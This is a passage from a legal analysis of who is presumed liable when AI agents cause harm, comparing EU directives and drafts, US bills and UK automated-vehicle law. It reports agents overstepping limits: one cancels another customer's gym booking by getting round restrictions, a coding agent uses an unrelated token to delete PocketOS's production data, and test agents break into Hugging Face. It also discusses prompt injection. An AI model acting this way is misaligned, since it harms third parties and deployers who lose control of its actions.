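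The report also bears on whether software can commit a wrong. The experts wanted operators to be liable for autonomous technology as they would be for a human helper, which in Germany would allow them the careful employer's defence under section 831. A court would at first compare a surgical robot with a human surgeon, so a cut twice as long as a surgeon's would count as misconduct. Once robots outperformed surgeons, the court would compare the robot with others on the market. The experts found this approach the most convincing but did not reach a final conclusion.

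### An operator who must prove it was careful

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a draft regulation that adopts some of this advice. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it did not create any law, because Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose one.

The draft applies to two kinds of "operator". A frontend operator, such as Andrew, benefits from using the system and has some control over the risk. A backend operator, which may include a model company, continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. The draft leaves out backend operators that product liability law already covers.

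The operator of a high-risk system on an official list would be strictly liable, even if it proved it had taken care, and would have to carry insurance. Only force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, would excuse it. In return, the draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that causes economic loss. Each cap limits the combined compensation for everyone harmed by the same operation of the system, so four people with injury claims of €1 million each from one accident would receive €500,000 each.

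Most everyday agents would fall under the draft's other rule, in article 8. Once the claimant proves that an AI system caused the harm and that the defendant operated the system, the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Like Morgan's presumption, this rule shifts the burden of persuasion, so the defendant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The operator can rebut the presumption in two ways. It can show that someone activated the system without the operator's knowledge, although it had taken all reasonable measures to prevent this. Or it can show that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. It cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

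The draft's introductory notes make this test easier to meet. Under them, a court should presume that an operator selected the system carefully if it was certified, and maintained it carefully if the operator installed every update. A court should also presume careful operation if the operator regularly monitored the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. The notes also recommend lighter duties for consumers. But the monitoring condition suits agents badly, because people use them to avoid watching each step.

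Article 8 would make even a careful operator compensate the victim if a third party interfered with the system and is untraceable or has no money. This probably covers prompt injection, since the planted text changes what the agent does. The presumption of fault would therefore work much like strict liability for such attacks.

### A presumed link between fault and output

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, takes a narrower approach. Under the draft, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The court may then presume that the fault led to the output, which is the hardest of the three points for an outsider to see.

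The presumption applies only if the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred and the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output. Such influence is likely if an operator fails to keep a system within its permitted area and it does damage outside that area, but not if the operator merely forgets to register with an authority. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

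Fault itself would be presumed only if a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. A claimant with a plausible case could ask for such an order. The court would then presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The order would cover only evidence that the defendant has, so unlike the 2019 proposal, it would not help the claimant if the system never kept a log.

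Three further limits depend on the type of system and user:

- With a high-risk system, the defendant can block the presumption of causation by showing that the claimant has reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise.
- With any other system, the court must find that proving the link would be excessively difficult.
- A private user faces the presumption only after materially interfering with how the system operates, or after failing to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

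The removed gym customer would have gained very little from this. The customer's main difficulty is proving that Andrew was careless, and the draft still requires that proof. The disclosure rule would not cover Andrew's log either, because gym bookings are not a high-risk use under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety.

Agence Europe's *AI Liability Directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes a study in which the European Parliament's research service called for a broader law on software, with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. But Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in February 2025, centre-right, liberal and far-right groups on Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposed directive.

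By then the Commission had announced that it would probably withdraw the draft, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, warned of a "Wild West". The Commission formally withdrew the draft on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

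Some supporters of AI liability rules did not regret the proposal's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the same committee, recommends making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), Bertolini expected the withdrawal to leave countries with diverging rules but considered the original proposal worse than no legislation. The gym case gives that view some support, because a presumption of causation complicates a lawsuit without helping a claimant who cannot prove fault.

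### When a court must presume a defect

The surviving rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant unless one of its presumptions applies.

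Article 9 lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can also make the defendant present the material in an understandable form. Otherwise, an AI developer could comply by handing over millions of lines of unexplained logs.

A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. It must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

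Article 10 has a more general provision for complex products. The court must presume the defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure. This can make a real difference in many continental European courts, where the judge must be convinced of a fact, a higher standard than likelihood. It would add almost nothing in an American civil court, because likelihood is already the standard of proof there.

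The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The 2019 experts wanted to abolish this defence for new digital technology. The defence could help AI developers, because their models often behave in ways that nobody predicted. However, a developer that did not predict a particular error may still have been able to discover the general weakness that caused it. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

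The table sets out the main presumptions in the four texts.

| Text | Basic fact | Presumed fact | Party burdened | What rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert report, 2019 | A log is missing or withheld | Whatever the log was needed to prove | Operator or producer | Other evidence that the fact is untrue |
| Parliament's draft, 2020 | The defendant's AI system caused harm | Fault | Operator | Proof of care in all four steps, or of activation without the operator's knowledge |
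| Commission's draft, 2022 | Fault that probably influenced the output, and damage from the output | The fault led to the output | Provider or user | Proof that the fault could not have caused the damage |
| Directive, 2024 | Evidence withheld, safety rule broken or obvious malfunction | Defect | Manufacturer | Proof that the product was safe enough |
| Directive, 2024 | A defect, and damage typical of it | The defect caused the damage | Manufacturer | Proof of another cause |

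### Who and what the directive leaves out

An ordinary deployer is not a manufacturer, so the directive does not make a company or a private user liable just for using an agent. A company does count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on an agent or substantially modifies one and then supplies it to others. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

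Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, which covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A freelance designer injured by a defective robot can claim lost earnings, because they result from the injury. If an agent sells the designer's shares at a bad price, the loss is purely economic and the designer has no claim under the directive. Many mistakes by shopping, booking and trading agents will cause only this kind of loss.

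National law may still provide a claim in these cases. The directive stops member states from setting stricter or looser rules for defective products, with a few exceptions, but it does not affect claims based on contract or fault. A German claimant could therefore argue that section 831 applies by analogy, and a member state could introduce its own presumption of fault against deployers.

Timing creates another gap. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A correction in May 2026 made the cut-off a day earlier. Without it, products released on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive. Private parties generally cannot sue each other under an EU directive until a member state has written it into national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait.

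### The gym case under the 2020 and 2024 texts

If the waitlist incident had happened in Europe, with Parliament's 2020 draft in force and an agent new enough for the 2024 directive to apply, the customer would lose under both on the reported facts. No presumption would help, because a lost place in a class is not an injury or damage to property, and it did not cause the serious non-physical harm and economic loss that the 2020 draft also covers. The 2024 directive also covers the destruction of data, but only data that are not used professionally, and the reservation the agent deleted was part of the gym's business records.

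The presumptions start to matter if the harm is more serious. Suppose the class was a rehabilitation session, a place that would have gone to the customer came free, and a doctor testifies that missing the session set back the customer's recovery from knee surgery. Both texts cover harm to health.

Under the 2020 draft, the customer sues Andrew and proves that Andrew's agent made the cancellation and that this led to the setback. The court then presumes that Andrew was at fault unless he shows that he chose a suitable agent, set it up properly, monitored it and kept it updated. His attempt to reverse the removal afterwards would not be enough. If he knew that the agent had already got round the gym's booking restrictions, he would find it hard to prove that he monitored it properly, even under the lighter duties for consumers. The customer would probably win.

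Under the 2024 directive, Andrew's carelessness does not make him liable, because he did not make the agent. The customer has to sue a developer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the OpenClaw project. The other possible defendant is Anthropic, if its model was the one in use and was itself defective.

A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so Steinberger's remark that the latest models usually refuse such requests would not by itself prove a defect. The cancellation is also not clearly an "obvious malfunction", since the software found a way to do what Andrew had asked about. The customer's best chance is to ask for Anthropic's test results. If the company withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If it disclosed tests showing that the model reliably avoided harming third parties, the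 customer would probably lose. If Anthropic were liable, it could not reduce what it owed by blaming Andrew or the gym's missing check, because a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability under the directive.

The customer is therefore compensated only under the 2020 draft if Andrew was careless and the model was sound, and only under the 2024 directive if he was careful and the model was defective. Parliament intended the two to work together and described them in 2020 as "two pillars of a common liability framework", but the EU has adopted only the rules for manufacturers.

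### Calls for a new liability act

The missing rules came up again in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, disagreed. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports his objection that the act's fines may punish a company without compensating anyone. He is right that a fine does not pay the victim, although a proven breach of a safety rule can trigger the presumption of defect in a product claim.

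In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal, saying the Commission had supported it but national governments were reluctant. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act.

The 2024 directive already treats software much like a physical product, but people who lose only money, or who are harmed by a careless deployer, need a different kind of rule. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Her comparison describes what the directive largely covers, so it is a poor guide to what is missing.

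Van Sparrentak also demands that a new act cover the testing and development of AI, where the gap is clearer. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could often prove this for a model still in testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in summer 2026. Because Hugging Face is a company, the directive would not have given it a claim even if the agents had already been on sale.

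## Who is presumed responsible: developer, deployer or account holder

OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody had to choose between developer and deployer. In the gym case the developer and deployer were different parties, and a presumption of responsibility has to apply to one of them. American lawmakers have mostly taken other approaches. California has removed a defence that developers and users might have raised, and members of Congress have proposed new standards of liability. The clearest presumption in the bills before Congress would protect companies that supply AI agents.

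### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. It creates no presumption and no new right to sue. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and blame other people or companies.

If the removed customer sued Andrew in California, Andrew could not argue in his defense that the agent had acted on its own, but he could argue that he had no reason to expect it to cancel a stranger's booking. Judges will have to separate these arguments even though both rest on much the same evidence, namely that the agent did something Andrew had not asked for and did not check with him first.

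AB 316 has more effect when a company blames its software as if it were a separate party, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. It probably also stops juries from assigning part of the fault to the AI system, as mock jurors did when they assigned it 15%. But a customer who knows only the name on the account would still lose, because the claimant must still prove that Andrew was careless.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and make the owner or user who directed or employed a system responsible for the harm it caused. Developers would remain liable for defects under product liability law. An owner could rebut a presumption of fault by proving careful supervision, but the bill assigns responsibility outright and would not allow that defence.

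### Suing the developer first

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and make their developers the main defendants. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee.

A claimant could hold the developer liable by proving one of four things: the developer designed the system carelessly, the developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings, the system did not live up to an express promise, or the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Liability is strict on the last ground. The claimant always has the burden of persuasion and must also prove that the failing caused the harm.

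The bill's definition of a system's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody designed what the agent did. A claimant who alleges a bad design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. In the gym case, the customer would again need test results that only the developers have.

The bill in Congress would ease this problem by letting a jury infer a defect from the incident alone if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from something else. As with res ipsa loquitur, the jury could also decline to draw that inference. A system that broke a relevant safety law would automatically count as defective. The bill's one explicit presumption is narrow. A developer would not have to warn about an obvious risk, but courts would have to presume that a risk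 was not obvious to a user under 18.

Deployers get much lighter treatment. Anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes is a deployer, so the definition covers Andrew, whom the EU's AI Act leaves out. He would be liable only if he had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected, and that alters the system's purpose, design or use. Asking a general-purpose assistant for a better place on a waitlist is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse. Ordinary carelessness, such as failing to set a confirmation step, would not make him liable either.

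Section 302 of the U.S. Senate bill determines whether the deployer stays in the case. When the customer sues both Andrew and the developer, the court must dismiss Andrew at his request if he neither modified nor misused the system and the developer is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay a likely judgment. But if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, Andrew can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. He could then claim the money back from the developer, but he would recover little if the developer were bankrupt.

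Andrew's liability would therefore depend more on the developer's finances than on his own conduct. He could have to pay for harm caused by a defect in OpenClaw if the project had no money, even though he had no part in the design and however carefully he had supervised the agent. But if the defect was in Anthropic's model, he would not be liable even if he had been careless. This rule is not a presumption of fault, because evidence of care would make no difference.

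The bill's dismissal rule shares one advantage with a presumption. A party that asks for dismissal normally has to show that the conditions are met, so Andrew would have a reason to find out which company made the faulty part and help bring it into the case. The customer could not easily do that, because they may not know which model the agent used. But the bill refers throughout to "the developer" and does not explain how the rule works when an agent combines one company's model with another's software.

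Andrew might still be liable after a dismissal. The rule applies to suits brought under the bill, which would override state law only where the two conflict. The customer could still bring an ordinary negligence claim in state court, and Andrew could argue that Congress had chosen to excuse deployers who were merely careless. The bill does not settle who would be right.

The bill covers a wider range of losses than the EU's product liability directive. It includes financial injury, so losing a paid place in a class might count. But the section that creates the right to sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, so Hugging Face would have trouble bringing a claim, even though the heading of the section on developers refers to "harm to business or consumer".

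In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, responded that the proposal would set back American AI and the economy. Another concern is that, under the bill, a business that recklessly deploys an agent without modifying or intentionally misusing it would face little risk from the federal claim as long as its supplier was solvent.

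### A presumption that protects suppliers

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack the same day. The bill covers agents that shop, post and manage accounts for consumers. It would require large online platforms to let a user's agent do what the user could do, and companies supplying such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

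Registered agents would owe duties to their users, and certification by an approved body would create a rebuttable presumption that an agent had complied with them. This presumption favours the supplier, whom a victim would want to hold responsible. If a user complained that an agent had been careless with an order, the FTC would presume that a certified supplier had met its obligations unless evidence showed otherwise.

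The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner released in June, would require an agent to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It would bar the agent from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm. The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

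All of these duties benefit the user, and several would do nothing for a stranger like the removed gym customer. Andrew's agent got him the better place in the queue that he wanted. Under this draft, the customer could not demand the agent's records from its supplier or use the complaint procedure, which is open only to users, platforms and agents. The customer could still seek the records from Andrew in a lawsuit, where they might help. But the draft excuses an agent from producing any records that its user has told it to delete, so Andrew could have erased the best evidence of what happened.

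The draft requires a supplier to take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the rules, but attributes the agents' own violations to the supplier only if they form "a pattern or practice". A single purchase that broke the rules would not be enough unless it also revealed that the supplier's safeguards were inadequate.

People who run their own agents count as suppliers under the draft. This would have applied to Andrew if his gym had used a platform with more than 50 million American customers, the draft's threshold for a large platform. He would have had to register with the FTC before his agent could use the platform's special interface, and he would have owed duties of care mainly to himself.

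The bill does not specify who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not define when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and suppliers should share the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user might argue that the agent broke its duty to respect reasonable expectations, but the hotel would still want to be paid.

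The lack of a rule on losses is hard to defend in a bill that requires platforms to admit agents. That requirement gives platforms less freedom to avoid agents' mistakes, although they could still exclude agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud. The U.S. Senate record shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which could add such a rule.

### Hacking, recklessness and reasonable care

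Two proposals followed in October 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Hawley argued for the first at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He compared agents to products and said that if a recklessly made one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill had already been introduced.

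US Senator Murphy's AI agent liability bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law whose intent requirement fits AI agents poorly. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes a separate test for each party. An operator, meaning a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

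Roll Call summarises the plan more simply, as liability for reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. The fuller account's "should have known" is a standard of ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness and which criminal law seldom punishes. If that account is accurate, developers would face a stricter test than the people who deploy their agents.

OpenAI would have found the developer's test difficult after the Hugging Face attack. It knew about its agents' hacking abilities because it was testing them, so the dispute would have been over whether it had isolated the agents with reasonable care. Andrew had asked about a waitlist, and nothing in the reports suggests he knew that his agent would cause damage by hacking. Even if cancelling the reservation counted as hacking, the customer might have no civil claim, because private suits under the existing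 act usually require losses of at least $5,000.

As described in the published accounts, neither test shifts the burden of proof. The bill would help victims by changing what they have to prove about the defendant's state of mind. That could greatly help a company like Hugging Face, which can afford investigators and already knows what it lost.

The second proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

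This would be the most useful of the federal proposals for the gym customer. The customer would not need to know what Andrew told the agent or whether he was careless, but would still have to link the harm to the agent and identify its developer. The developer could not escape liability by proving it had tested the agent well, which would be its main defence under a presumption of fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for AI developers at Hawley's hearing, although he also thought the flexible common law of torts could already address part of the problem.

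| Measure | Status | Main target | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Developers, modifiers and users | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | Introduced in 2025 | Owner or user | Assigns responsibility outright |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Developer, with the deployer as a substitute | Sets new standards and permits an inference of defect |
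| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Supplier of the agent | Sets duties towards users and presumes that certified agents comply |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Developer and operator | Sets a new standard for hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developer | Removes reasonable care as a defence |

### The case for each party

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). A developer can fix a weakness once for everyone who uses the model, and it is more likely than most users to be able to pay damages.

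But Bessent's principle that creators are liable for whatever they build goes further than existing law, and applying it would take a statute much like Trahan's. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Few precedents under that law settle who pays for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the gaps in liability are most serious for model developers.

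A presumption against the developer can also be unfair because the model company sees only part of what happened. If Andrew had told his agent to clear the waitlist by any means, Anthropic could be the wrong party to blame and still lack the records to prove it. A presumption that the model was defective is fairer, because the company can rebut it with its own tests.

Deployers do have those records, and they benefit from the agent's work. That supports presuming that an agent was working for its deployer. It is a weaker reason for presuming that the deployer was careless, particularly when the deployer is a private person who cannot inspect the model or predict how it will respond to an unusual website. A business that runs hundreds of agents can test them and is better placed to prove what it did.

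Four British regulators issued a joint statement about deployers on 30 October 2026. Regulators can enforce companies' existing duties, but such a statement cannot create a presumption for private lawsuits. British claimants depend largely on negligence, which requires them to prove fault, and on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That act makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but it predates software sold as a download, and whether it applies to an agent that exists only as code is uncertain.

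The account holder's one advantage as a defendant is that the victim can find him. But the name on the account may belong to the wrong person, such as an employee who registered an account that the employer's agent uses. The account holder can also be the main victim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a reported case in which Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without authorisation.

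It would make sense to presume only that the account holder put the agent to work, and to let him rebut this by identifying the person who did. Florida has much the same rule for car owners. Andrew could not rebut the presumption this way because he was also the deployer, but an employee could name the employer and leave the case. The victim would then have a defendant who knew something about the agent's instructions.

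### Moving responsibility as autonomy rises

All these rules decide in advance which party is responsible. A Berlin technology policy think tank, interface, proposes instead that responsibility should move from the user to the developer as an agent's autonomy increases. It models this proposal on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

That act applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, which reduces the risk that it cannot pay. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals the user to take over and gives enough time to do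 so, the immunity ends when that time runs out, whether or not the user has responded.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the user was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Britain thus avoids a presumption by making one solvent party pay first and leaving insurers and companies to establish who was at fault. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027.

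The appeal for AI agents is that responsibility would follow control. If Andrew's agent had shown him a button reading "remove the person in first place" and he had clicked it, he would be an obvious person to hold responsible. If he had given it only a goal, and it had found and used the flaw by itself, the developer would have had more influence over what happened. The actual case is closer to the second, so interface's approach would probably direct the customer towards a developer.

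Cars are easier to sort in this way because a car is either driving itself or not, and the authorities have approved the feature that does it. An agent may ask permission before one step and take the next twenty without asking. Users also control much of its autonomy. If Andrew had switched off a confirmation step, a rule based only on autonomy would shift responsibility to the developer because of Andrew's own choice. The rule would need to be based on how much freedom the developer designed the agent to have, and make users responsible for removing safeguards.

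Developers could also exploit the rule by making agents ask for approval constantly. Users would soon click "yes" without reading, and each click would move responsibility back to them. The British rule on handing over control suggests a limit, because it requires that the driver have enough time to respond. An approval should count against Andrew only if the agent's request made it plain that another customer would lose a place.

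A legislature could presume that the developer is responsible unless the developer shows that a person knowingly approved the harmful step. The developer could easily rebut this presumption if its own servers had recorded the approval. With OpenClaw, the record would be on Andrew's machine, so the legislature would also have to require deployers to disclose their logs. Otherwise, a developer could end up paying for a removal that Andrew had approved.

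## How the presumption is rebutted, and with what evidence

A defendant can contest a presumption about an AI agent by disputing whose agent it was, why it caused harm or how carefully anyone supervised it. A successful challenge may defeat the victim's claim, or may only let the defendant recover some of what it pays from another company. A deletion at a small software firm in April 2026 raises most of these questions, and both the firm and its hosting company published accounts of it.

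### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit in which the hosting company Railway stores a customer's data.

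To do this, the agent used an API token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its user to delete volumes, including the one that held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

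The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had been in contact with Crane.

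Suppose one of the rental firms sues over that weekend's losses. PocketOS deployed the agent and held the Railway account, so a presumption against either deployers or account holders would apply to it. The rental firm could easily prove the basic fact, since Crane has said publicly that his company's agent deleted the data. The firm's contract with PocketOS might limit what it could claim, and American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. This example sets those obstacles aside and assumes a statute that requires a deployer to persuade the court it was not at fault.

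### Whose agent, and whose login

The table lists the possible grounds of rebuttal. Its last column gives the effect that each ought to have under such a statute.

| Ground | What the deployer must prove | Who usually holds the proof | Effect on the victim's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not this agent | The act came from somewhere else | The service where it happened, and the deployer | Ends it |
| Stolen account | An outsider used the login | The account provider | Ends it, unless the deployer guarded the login badly |
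| Prompt injection | Planted text caused the act | The deployer, often with the developer's help | Ends it only with proof of sensible precautions |
| Exceeded authority | The act went beyond what the deployer allowed | The deployer | None, but may support recovery from the developer |
| Defect | The model or software was not safe enough | The developer | None by itself, but allows recovery from the developer |
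| Reasonable care | The deployer chose, limited and supervised the agent sensibly | The deployer | Ends it |

A deployer who says the act came from somewhere else must prove that their agent did not do it. In the gym case, Andrew could compare the time of the cancellation in the gym's records with his agent's log. If the agent was not running then, the claim against him should fail, and he should not have to find out who cancelled the booking. His log would carry little weight if he could have edited it, so the gym's record of the session, including the device and network address, would matter more.

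Such records may not reveal whether a person or an agent acted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from any script with a valid token. If Crane had denied that his agent was involved, Railway's records would have shown only that the request used PocketOS's token.

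Proof that a login was stolen should also end the claim, provided the account holder guarded the login properly. The provider can usually supply the evidence, such as a record of a login from an unfamiliar device just after a password reset. In Florida, a car owner who states in an affidavit that a thief had the car must include a police report. A similar requirement for stolen logins would discourage false reports of theft, but the account holder should not have to name the thief.

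PocketOS might try a variation on the theft defence, since nobody had given the agent the token it used. The argument should fail because the theft defence protects people from liability for what outsiders do, and PocketOS had itself brought in the agent and left the token in a file the agent could read.

### Tricked, disobedient or defective

To prove prompt injection, the deployer must show that the agent read the planted text and that the text caused the harmful act. The agent's log should contain the text. The deployer can test causation by running the agent repeatedly on the same task, with and without the text. If the agent did the harmful thing in 40 of 50 runs with the text and in none of 50 runs without it, that would be strong evidence that the text was the cause. The test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. The attacker may also have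 removed the text from the website, leaving the deployer's saved copy as the only one.

A deployer that proves a prompt injection attack caused the harm should also have to prove that it took some precautions, such as requiring its own approval before the agent made payments or deleted anything. Developers and businesses have known about prompt injection for years. The argument for letting proof of the attack end the claim is that the attacker is the wrongdoer and the deployer may be another victim. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions such an attack at PocketOS.

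PocketOS has a much better argument that its agent exceeded its authority, because nobody had asked for a deletion. But employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden, and deployers should be too, unless the other party knew of the limit or could have checked it. If Heyneman's agent had shown the Davos organisers a spending limit of 500 francs, they could hardly have held him to a sponsorship costing 24,000.

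Crane blames defects in Cursor's and Railway's products. He quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy production environments, and he objects that Railway let a single request delete live data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), on Railway's support forum, a customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, makes a similar complaint. A Railway employee replied that the documentation warned that such deletions were permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its dashboard.

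The warning helps Railway, but PocketOS can use the dashboard's 48-hour recovery period to prove that a safer design was already in use. After the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the period would also cover requests from programs. American evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using a later repair to prove an earlier defect, but they allow it as proof that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes this. PocketOS would not need the later repair because it could rely on the dashboard.

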